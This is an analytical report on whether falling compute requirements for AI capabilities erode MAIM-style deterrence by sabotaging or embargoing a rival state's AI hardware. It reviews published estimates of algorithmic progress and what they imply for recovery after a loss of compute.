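# How falling compute requirements weaken deterrence by denial of AI compute

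## What does it mean to deter an AI project by denying it compute?

Compute denial means destroying a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) hardware, or cutting off its supply, so that the rival cannot build an AI system that others consider dangerous. "Compute" means the computing hardware available to a project, or the number of calculations that hardware performs. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that major states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Large data centers full of AI chips are the most visible targets. But as researchers find better methods, a given AI capability requires less compute, and threatening a rival's hardware is less effective if the rival can manage with less of it.

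Suppose a state plans to train a model for 90 days on 100,000 advanced chips, and a rival destroys 90,000 of them before training starts. In this invented example, the state has no hidden chips and buys no replacements. If the work divides evenly among chips, the remaining 10,000 would need 900 days, a delay of 810 days, or about 27 months. If better methods cut the required calculations to a third a year after the strike, the remaining chips could train the same model in 300 days. A state that waited for those methods before starting would finish 665 days after the strike, about 19 months later than it originally planned. If the methods instead cut the calculations to a tenth, training would take 90 days and the delay would be one year. The delay caused by losing nine-tenths of the chips therefore depends heavily on how fast methods improve.

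### Denial and punishment

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching harmful consequences to it. Strategists divide deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invader cannot expect to win. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the action, such as economic sanctions, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. The Atlantic Council (2021) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who says that in military terms punishment threatens an opponent's population and industry, while denial convinces the opponent that he will not achieve his goals on the battlefield.

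A state that weighs the consequences of an AI project goes ahead when *pV* is greater than *c*, where *V* is what it expects to gain if the project succeeds, *p* is the chance of success, and *c* is what it expects to lose by trying, including through others' responses. Denial works mainly by lowering *p*, and punishment by raising *c*. Nakao (2019) makes a similar distinction in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, where denial disrupts the aggressor's forces ("guns") and so raises the chance of stopping him, while punishment damages civilian values ("butter") and so raises his losses.

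Strategists often prefer denial to punishment when it is feasible. MIRI, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, notes that credible denial tends to be more stable and less prone to escalation, but that it may be too weak unless it makes failure nearly certain. That condition is hard to meet when the prize is world dominance, because a very large *V* can outweigh *c* even at a modest *p*.

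Zilincik (2026) warns in *Legacies Worth Considering* that analysts of denial cause confusion when they neglect its roots in two separate traditions, coercion and control. Coercion tries to influence the rival's decision, while control removes the option whatever the rival decides. A threat to bomb a data center if training begins is coercion. A ban on chip sales already in force is closer to control, and it can slow a project whose leaders never felt deterred. Falling compute requirements matter for both, but deterrence also requires the rival to believe in advance that losing the compute would stop its project.

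### Training runs, clusters and effective compute

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to process a very large body of data. After each batch, the chips adjust the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its behavior. A training run is one complete training process, which takes weeks or months for the most capable models. The chips used for a run form a cluster, connected by a very fast network so that they act as one machine.

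Frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day, is concentrated in a few large sites mostly because it needs a fast network between chips. At each step, thousands of chips calculate their share of the adjustment to the model and must combine the results before moving on, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Power, cooling and skilled staff are also cheaper in bulk. Distributed training, in which one model trains across several separate sites over ordinary networks, reduces the need for large sites but is less efficient. Progress in it matters for deterrence because many small sites are harder to find and destroy than one large one.

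Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. If each of the 100,000 chips in the example performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of training. The 10,000 surviving chips would perform a tenth of that in the same time.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, with hardware held constant. It covers improvements in model design, training procedures and data. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. It includes gains from copying the leader, so it can be faster than progress at the frontier. A country that has lost its clusters and hopes to match its rival's existing capabilities would benefit especially from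 catch-up progress.

Effective compute puts hardware and methods into one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose 10,000 of a state's chips survive a strike and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years, those chips can do as much as 90,000 chips could with the methods available at the time of the strike. The state has almost regained its pre-strike capacity without receiving any new chips.

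The rival has recovered only in absolute terms. A competitor that kept its own 100,000 chips and uses the same methods now has the equivalent of 900,000, which is still ten times as much as the rival has. Whether compute denial has failed by then depends on its aim. Algorithmic progress has nearly undone the strike if the aim was to keep the rival from ever building a particular kind of dangerous model, but not if it was to stop the rival from getting ahead, since the gap is as wide as it was on the day of the strike.

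Besides training, an AI project needs chips to test new ideas and to run finished models. MIRI reports that Hendrycks's example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a fleet would lead within months to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state could train one such AI researcher on its surviving hardware and still lack the chips to run thousands of copies.

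### Striking clusters and starving projects

A state can deny a rival compute by attacking the hardware it already has or by blocking its supply of new hardware. The attack can be a missile strike, sabotage, or a cyberattack that wrecks cooling or power. The rival loses compute immediately, but the attacker risks retaliation, particularly if the attack is open. Blocking supply, chiefly through export controls on chips and the machines that make them, is nonviolent but slower. The rival keeps the hardware it has and falls behind as others buy more and newer chips.

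If a strike isn't backed by an embargo, the rival can order replacements. The setback, meaning the extra time a project needs because it lost compute, then depends on how quickly suppliers can deliver and builders can restore the site. An embargo alone leaves the existing clusters running. In both cases, better algorithms let the rival do more with the compute it has, whether that is what survived a strike or, under an embargo, its old stock and any smuggled chips. Smuggling on a scale too small to matter at first may therefore become significant as algorithms improve.

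### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known proposal for this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The three authors argue that a state racing toward an AI strong enough to give it a monopoly on power threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. It could dominate them if it keeps control, and everyone may die if it doesn't. The authors therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They think rivals can do this because AI companies are open to espionage, training runs are easy to disrupt, and data centers are easy to attack. A government that understands this should expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, and should hold back. The authors describe this as the default situation between great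 powers, which exists without any treaty, but they want states to stabilize it by making their readiness to act known and by agreeing on what counts as a threatening project.

The attacks form an escalation ladder. The examples in the table come from the paper, and the last column is this report's inference about what each rung would do to hardware.

| Rung | Examples | Effect on the rival's compute |
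|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities | None, but the attacker learns where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's parameters, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Some chips fail early; most survive |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacks on data centers or their power plants, deletion of code | Chips stand idle until engineers repair the damage |
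| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or their power plants | Chips burn, or lose power for a long time |
| Broader hostilities | Strikes on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Losses on a national scale, with further costs on top |

Most of the ladder is denial, since it lowers the project's chance of success. MIRI observes that the top rung crosses into punishment, because a threat against assets unrelated to AI does not affect whether the project works. MAIM therefore covers more than compute denial. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather states invest in cyberattacks than in missiles, and they call kinetic strikes on data centers probably unnecessary. Several of the cyberattacks they describe, such as corrupting the training data, leave every chip intact and only delay the project.

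When subtler methods fail, the threat still depends on the ability to attack data centers. According to the authors, data centers above ground currently have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an enemy could sabotage the site during construction. Large sites are also visible in satellite images.

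Compute is exposed, and it is also the input that the paper ties most closely to capability. The paper reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. It also notes that chips are physical and can be controlled directly, unlike algorithms and data. The correlation supports restricting chips as a way to limit capability, but it does not show how long the restriction would work. At any given date, models with more compute will tend to be better, but the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can still fall every year.

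*Superintelligence Strategy* also covers starving AI projects of compute, proposing export controls and chip tracking in its chapter on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue actors. It relies mainly on the threat of sabotage for deterrence between superpowers. Chip controls would have to do more to hold back a great power than to stop the actors in that chapter, because a great power has its own engineers and money, and perhaps its own chip factories.

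"Superintelligence Strategy" devotes one sentence to a future in which AI needs less hardware. The sentence is in a passage on inspection, which suggests that trusted AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report whether a facility is building destabilizing models, without revealing secrets. The paper says this could help in "the far future", when AI development needs less centralization or fewer computational resources. It therefore accepts that the vulnerability of large data centers may not last, and it expects verification to take its place. The paper gives no date or rate for the change, and it doesn't explain how inspectors would learn of a small site that its owner had not declared.

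They also describe the MAIM standoff as temporary, "not meant to persist for decades". They want it to postpone superintelligence while states build up transparency and verification, and to end in slow development of the technology under multilateral supervision. For this plan to work, the threat has to remain effective until verification works, even as compute requirements fall.

### The erosion argument

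Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence may slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it for good. They point out that improvements in algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters in known places, and they find it hard to see how MAIM would stop these improvements. With enough time, they argue, these gains and progress in distributed training will let developers push past today's frontier without big data centers.

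Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls quickly.
2. It keeps falling after a strike or an embargo, for the country that has lost its compute as well as for everyone else.
3. The setback therefore shrinks, because surviving, rebuilt or hidden hardware becomes sufficient sooner.
4. A short setback does not deter a state that badly wants the result.

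The rate at which compute requirements fall can be measured, though it may differ between frontier progress and catch-up. It is harder to determine whether they would keep falling in a country after a strike on its clusters. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so the strike might slow the progress that is supposed to make up for it. But the country could also read published work, study models that others release, and steal research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that AI companies could secure their research against a superpower in the near term. That weakness is part of what makes sabotage feasible in their scheme, but it also means that a country without clusters may still obtain the methods that reduce its need for them.

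Even if requirements keep falling, the setback could still be long. In the example at the start, a threefold gain in a year cut the delay only from 27 months to 19. The length of the delay depends heavily on how much hardware survives, how soon new chips arrive, whether the rival must match a fixed capability or a moving frontier, and how many copies of the finished model it needs to run. The attacker may also be able to strike again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic options and research questions, lists several open questions about a sabotage regime, including how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly, and how long "compute breakout" would take. In nuclear policy, "breakout" means the dash from permitted activity to a weapon.

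Whether the threat of a short setback deters a state depends on how the state weighs the delay. A delay lowers *p*, the chance of success, only if another state gets there first in the meantime, the attacker can strike again, or money and political support run out. Otherwise, it only postpones the same prize. MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a state pursuing world dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a temporary pause would be useful because it would give people time to develop technical and social protections against advanced AI, but a strike could provide that time without deterring anyone.

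Falling compute requirements do not weaken deterrence by punishment, because a state can still threaten a rival's power grid, trade or armed forces. If denial weakens while governments fear a rival's superintelligence as much as before, they will be drawn toward these threats, which are at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of a wider war is greatest.

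## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

According to most published estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given language model capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A state that has lost nine-tenths of its chips can train a model as capable as before, in the same time, once the requirement has fallen tenfold. That takes 25 months if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, and less than 7 months if it falls by a factor of 60.

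Anson Ho reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but he warns that his guess might be different on another day. He prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because much of the gain may come from better data.

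### Two ways to calculate a rate

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from roughly how much compute went into each model and how well the model performs. They attribute to better methods whatever improvement the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the economic growth that remains after accounting for inputs.

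To estimate the rate, researchers need each model's release date, estimated training compute and measured capability. They can fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time, then calculate how much extra compute would improve capability as much as a year of better methods. Or they can pick a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and track how little compute later models needed to match it. Fitting an equation uses all the data but gives wrong answers if the equation is wrong. Matching models requires fewer assumptions, but there are often only a handful of models at each level.

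The best-known estimate comes from the equation method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by how accurately a model predicts text. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a fall of about 3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, still based on a 2024 study, and reports that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year. By those figures, better methods and bigger training runs have contributed comparable amounts to the growth of effective compute.

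The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023 and it covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. It therefore excludes the many recent gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason step by step. With updated data, Epoch AI keeps the central estimate of 3× but gives a wider 95 percent interval of 1.5× to 64×.

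The equation also assumes, falsely, that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the estimated rate is too low, because the equation attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. If the best methods belong to developers with little compute, the estimate is too high. Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

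### A worked example

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the equation method to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Good models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so no single test covers a long period. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

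score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this equation to all the scores at once places every model on one capability scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and its GPT-5 of 2025, at the highest reasoning setting, is at 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

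The researchers then related capability to training compute *F*, measured in FLOP:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* represents the quality of the methods and data. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but not in methods, so the study used families that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models in each. The study then used *k* to calculate *b* for every other model and measured how fast *b* rose among the most capable models at each date.

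In Meta's first LLaMA family, *k* is 0.18. With that slope, *b* rose by 0.30 a year, so a year of better methods raised capability by 0.30 with no additional compute. A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to multiply it by a factor *x* for which 0.18 × ln *x* = 0.30. This gives:

*x* = e^(0.30 / 0.18) ≈ 5

After a year of progress in methods, a developer therefore needed only about a fifth of the compute to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the size of the 90-day run in the 100,000-chip example, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later.

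The other two families give different answers:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Averaging *k* across the families gives the central estimate of about 6× a year. Together, the intervals range from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

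The range is so wide mostly because of *k*. A low *k* means that compute does little for capability, so methods must account for more of the past improvement, and each unit of improvement would have required more compute. Both effects raise the estimated rate. Because *k* is in an exponent, a modest drop from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate from 4× to 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. Although the capability scale draws on 179 models, the conversion into compute depends on twelve models from one company.

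They also estimated the rate in other ways. Estimating *k* from all models with known compute, instead of within families, lowers the rate to 2.7×. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and this approach attributes the gains from both to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20×. Using the models with the best methods at each date (the highest *b*), whether or not they were the most capable, gives about 9×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), whose result Epoch AI includes in its review, used a different statistical model and estimated 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

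### Matching an old score with less compute

As a check, Ho and colleagues also used the matching method. They took narrow bands of capability, found the first model in each band for which they had compute data, and looked for later models in the same band that had used less. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They consider these figures less reliable than their main estimate, and one of their examples shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. This gap arose because two companies with different methods released models close together, but extrapolating it to a full year would imply an improvement of more than 200 million times.

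*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a study for MIRI, uses matching as its main method. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The data cover 2023 to 2025. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate across thresholds was 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

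Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the 45-point threshold, where six models released between February and September 2025 give a rate of 30,000× a year. The trend line starts at Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and another company matched it with much less about a week later. Without that threshold, Scher's own weights give about 25× a year.

The 20-point threshold is the most informative, because GPT-4 scored just above it and the data cover the next 28 months, during which the compute requirement fell by about 9× a year. The thresholds at 5 and 15 points have records of similar length that also start from GPT-4, but the data lack weaker models that used less compute and may have passed these thresholds earlier, so the measured rates may be too high. The highest thresholds have at most a few months of data. Matching seems to show that compute requirements fell by roughly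 ten times a year over more than two years, and that faster rates come from shorter periods that began with an unusually inefficient model.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected to the result in a discussion under Scher's study. He argued that it was due to Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. He suggested separate figures for catching up with such models and for catching up with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah then withdrew the claim that they explained the result, though he still thought the figures unreliable.

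By the end, Scher and Shah disagreed less than the headline suggests. Shah thinks 3× is too low for catch-up progress. Both were asked, in effect, how much compute a developer would need in September 2026 to match a leading Chinese model from a year earlier. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall and Shah about thirteenfold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher also estimates an overall fall of 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

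Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on the tests. That is a fall of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run, so the extra compute used for each answer offsets part of the saving in training.

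### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 study measures how well a model predicts text, while the later ones use benchmark scores. A developer can raise benchmark scores without much improving the model's prediction of ordinary text, either by choosing training data that resembles the tasks or by teaching the model to reason. Benchmarks are easier to game, but they are closer to what a rival government would fear, such as a model's ability to do AI research or write malicious code.

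Some developers may tune their models to popular tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Either would make later models look more efficient than they are. The index that Scher used also gives much weight to tasks such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Ho and colleagues looked for tuning by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies publish results with those on which they do not. Models scored 0.12 higher on the first kind, on a capability scale where the yearly gain is 0.55, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that tuning has inflated the scores somewhat at most. The comparison does not show whether gains on any of these benchmarks carry over to long, open-ended work such as running a research program.

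Post-training can make the estimates too low or too high. Estimates that leave it out miss real progress. By one estimate that Epoch AI reports, the first reasoning models brought a gain on science and mathematics tests equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Including post-training is difficult because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Scher counts mostly pre-training compute, assuming that post-training usually adds less than 10 percent. Where a newer model used much more, as Grok 4 did, this approach wrongly attributes gains from the uncounted compute to better methods.

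Reasoning models also need more compute when they run. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because a single dangerous task costs little compared with what a malicious group can spend. But the extra compute matters a great deal for a state that wants thousands of AIs doing research around the clock, since the same surviving chips have to both train the models and run them.

Distillation may be the largest source of confusion. It means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability with less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to know what a given amount of compute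 can achieve on its own. Scher considers this a mistake when measuring catch-up progress, since later developers will use earlier models if they can. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. In the Rosetta Stone data the choice made little difference, with a rate of 5× including distilled models and 6× excluding them. But companies often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so the 6× figure may still include many distilled models.

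Finally, the companies that train the most capable models often keep their compute secret. If Scher's data had included OpenAI's o1, it would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute. The line for that level would then have started lower and fallen more slowly. At other levels, the missing data may hide progress, because a company that didn't disclose its compute may have been the first to match an old score with little compute. Shah expects that missing data usually make the estimated rate of decline too low.

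### Evidence for slower rates

A rate of 10× a year seems implausible over long periods. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet Epoch AI observes that the two models are not very different in design. Better data may account for much of the gain. Some innovations also save more compute in larger training runs, so part of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few old ideas in larger runs.

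*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training models, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced compute requirements less than tenfold since 2018, after the field adopted the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. This amounts to an efficiency gain of at most about 30 percent a year. The post attributes the rest of the savings to better data, distillation and engineering that keeps chips busy. It argues that the engineering gains are limited because a chip cannot be in use more than 100 percent of the time.

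The post tests this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the hardware for 2.5, better algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of calculations needed, which by this estimate fell 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The split between the four factors is a guess, but the total fall in cost is not. Nanochat is also a single project at a very small scale, and there is no evidence that it is the cheapest possible match for GPT-2 or that larger models would follow the same trend.

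*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for caution. It uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. If the compute needed for a given score were falling, newer models should have beaten the best scores that older models reached with the same compute. On four of six tasks they mostly did not, and the score limits estimated from earlier models held for later ones with an error below 2 percent. The clear exception was mathematical reasoning, where the attainable score kept rising. The result doesn't show that methods stood still, because a test on which the best models have almost stopped improving would hide progress. But it suggests that the fall in compute requirements differs greatly between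 skills, so an average over many benchmarks may be a poor guide to the skill that makes an AI project dangerous.

In his Epoch AI review, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still sees a decent case that the compute needed falls several-fold a year. Different methods, company statements and individual comparisons all give rates of that size. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, that improvement corresponds to a gain of 2× to 5× a year. A rate of at least 2× or 3× a year, measured by benchmark performance, is therefore plausible. Estimates of 20× or more rest on short series of recent models, for which distillation and uncounted compute are hardest to rule out.

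### Which rate applies after a loss of compute

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because researchers can compare the first model to reach a capability with later models that reached it using less compute. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed for a result that nobody obtained with them. They usually train several smaller models of different sizes and extrapolate, or rely on an equation like the one in the Rosetta Stone paper.

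Catch-up is likely to be faster than frontier progress, because a follower knows that the capability is achievable and may be able to train on the leader's outputs as well as copy its methods. Scher notes that frontier progress could still be large if more compute brings sharply diminishing returns there. An older method might then need an enormous training run to reach the new capability, and a better method would save nearly all of that compute.

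The rate that applies to a state that has lost its clusters depends on whether another country already has the capability it is trying to build. If so, the catch-up rate applies, because a state rebuilding towards, say, last year's best model can use published methods and, if it can get access, the outputs of models that already have the capability. Scher's 16× to 60× describes this case, though the 9× a year in the longest good series may be a safer guide for delays of two years or more.

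Even then, a particular state may not keep up with the measured rate. The matching method selects the world's most efficient developer at each step, and the state under attack may be less skilled or may not know the best methods. The state also needs an existing model to use as a teacher. Companies can refuse service to foreign users, and almost none would knowingly help a country under attack for its AI program. Models that anyone can download are harder to withhold. A state that kept a copy of its own best model can also use that as a teacher, so destroying the cluster that trained it does little to stop the state from training models of similar ability with less compute.

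A leader struck before it reaches a new capability has no such model to copy. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not lift a developer above the best model it can learn from with the same compute. The leader has to advance the frontier itself, so the most suitable estimate is the 6× a year from Ho and colleagues, who tracked the most capable models and tried to exclude distilled ones. That rate may still be too high for a state under attack, because it comes from years when leading developers had growing amounts of compute for experiments.

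MAIM is meant to deter a project that is about to gain a capability no rival has, and the leader's case is closest to this. Compute denial is therefore stronger against a bid to be first than catch-up rates suggest. This advantage lasts only until someone else, whether the attacker or a third country, builds the same kind of AI. The victim can then start to catch up, knowing that it can be done. A state that destroys a rival's clusters in order to win the race itself will shorten the delay it caused if it succeeds.

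A ban on training runs above a certain size is a harder case because it has to hold against every developer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in required compute and warns that a limit on training compute would have to fall as methods improve. The limit has to account for the most efficient developer anywhere, so the upper part of the range matters more to the people setting it than to an attacker who wants to delay one country.

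A state also needs chips to run its finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Its main evidence is the price of answering graduate-level science questions with freely downloadable models. After correcting for better hardware, Tadepalli finds that the compute needed for a given score fell about 3.2× a year. Because that figure comes from a few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates from training and gets about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

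The table converts these rates into the time that a tenfold fall would take if they held steady.

| What the state wants to do | Estimated yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Match a capability that another developer has shown | 20× (2× to 200×), Scher | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
| Reach a new capability | 6× (1× to 50×), Ho and colleagues | 15 months (7 months to never) |
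| Run a finished model at the same level of performance | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×), Tadepalli | 30 months (14 months to 5.5 years) |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the three rows is less certain than it looks from the central figures. If the order is right, a state that lost nine-tenths of its chips would have to wait longer for the fleet of AI researchers that Hendrycks fears than for the model itself. It could train a copy of an existing AI researcher within a year, but would need at least another year and a half before it could run as many copies as it had planned.

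## Would algorithms keep improving in a country that had lost its compute?

The estimated rates of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing, so they may not hold in a country that has just lost most of its chips. Such a country could still make fuller use of ideas its researchers already have, obtain ideas from abroad, or discover new ones. A strike on data centers would leave the first two options mostly intact, but discovering new ideas requires experiments that need chips.

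The experiments that improve algorithms take a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, and Chinese companies appear to have similar ratios. If a developer with that split lost 90 percent of its chips, it could keep its final training runs on schedule only by giving up its experiments.

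### How much past progress came from growing compute

The 2024 estimate that compute requirements fall about 3× a year implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain, but in small models they found far too few to account for it.

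They began with ablation experiments, reversing one feature of a model's design or training at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the features they tested, including the change from the pre-Transformer design, made a small model 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the savings overlap. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test, including better data, raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

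Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. Before the Transformer, most language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time. The team trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

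This happens because the two designs improve at different rates as compute *F* increases. Measured from the lowest error any model could reach, the errors follow two curves:

LSTM error = *aF*^(−*p*)

Transformer error = *bF*^(−*q*), with *q* greater than *p*

If a Transformer can match an LSTM's error with 1/*s* of the compute, the saving *s* grows in proportion to *F*^(1 − *p*/*q*). When *q* is larger than *p*, the saving therefore keeps growing with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the saving rises by about 63 percent a year for models whose compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the saving.

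One other change in the study depends on scale. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favored larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that developers with more compute should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but Kaplan's rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

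Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

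Two ideas therefore account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The researchers infer that growth in compute, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may have produced most of the measured progress.

If every developer had stopped inventing in 2022 and only trained larger models, efficiency measured against the LSTM would have kept rising by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with larger training runs. But the compute needed for any particular capability would not have fallen at all. After a strike, a country trying to reach a fixed capability with fewer chips benefits only if that compute requirement falls.

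The evidence for this explanation has a serious weakness. Anson Ho points out in his Epoch AI review that the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. The two main ideas still account for most of the reconstructed gains if the difference between the two curves is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured, but that check assumes the curves keep their shape. The study also ends in 2023, includes no experiments on data, and excludes the training that teaches models to reason.

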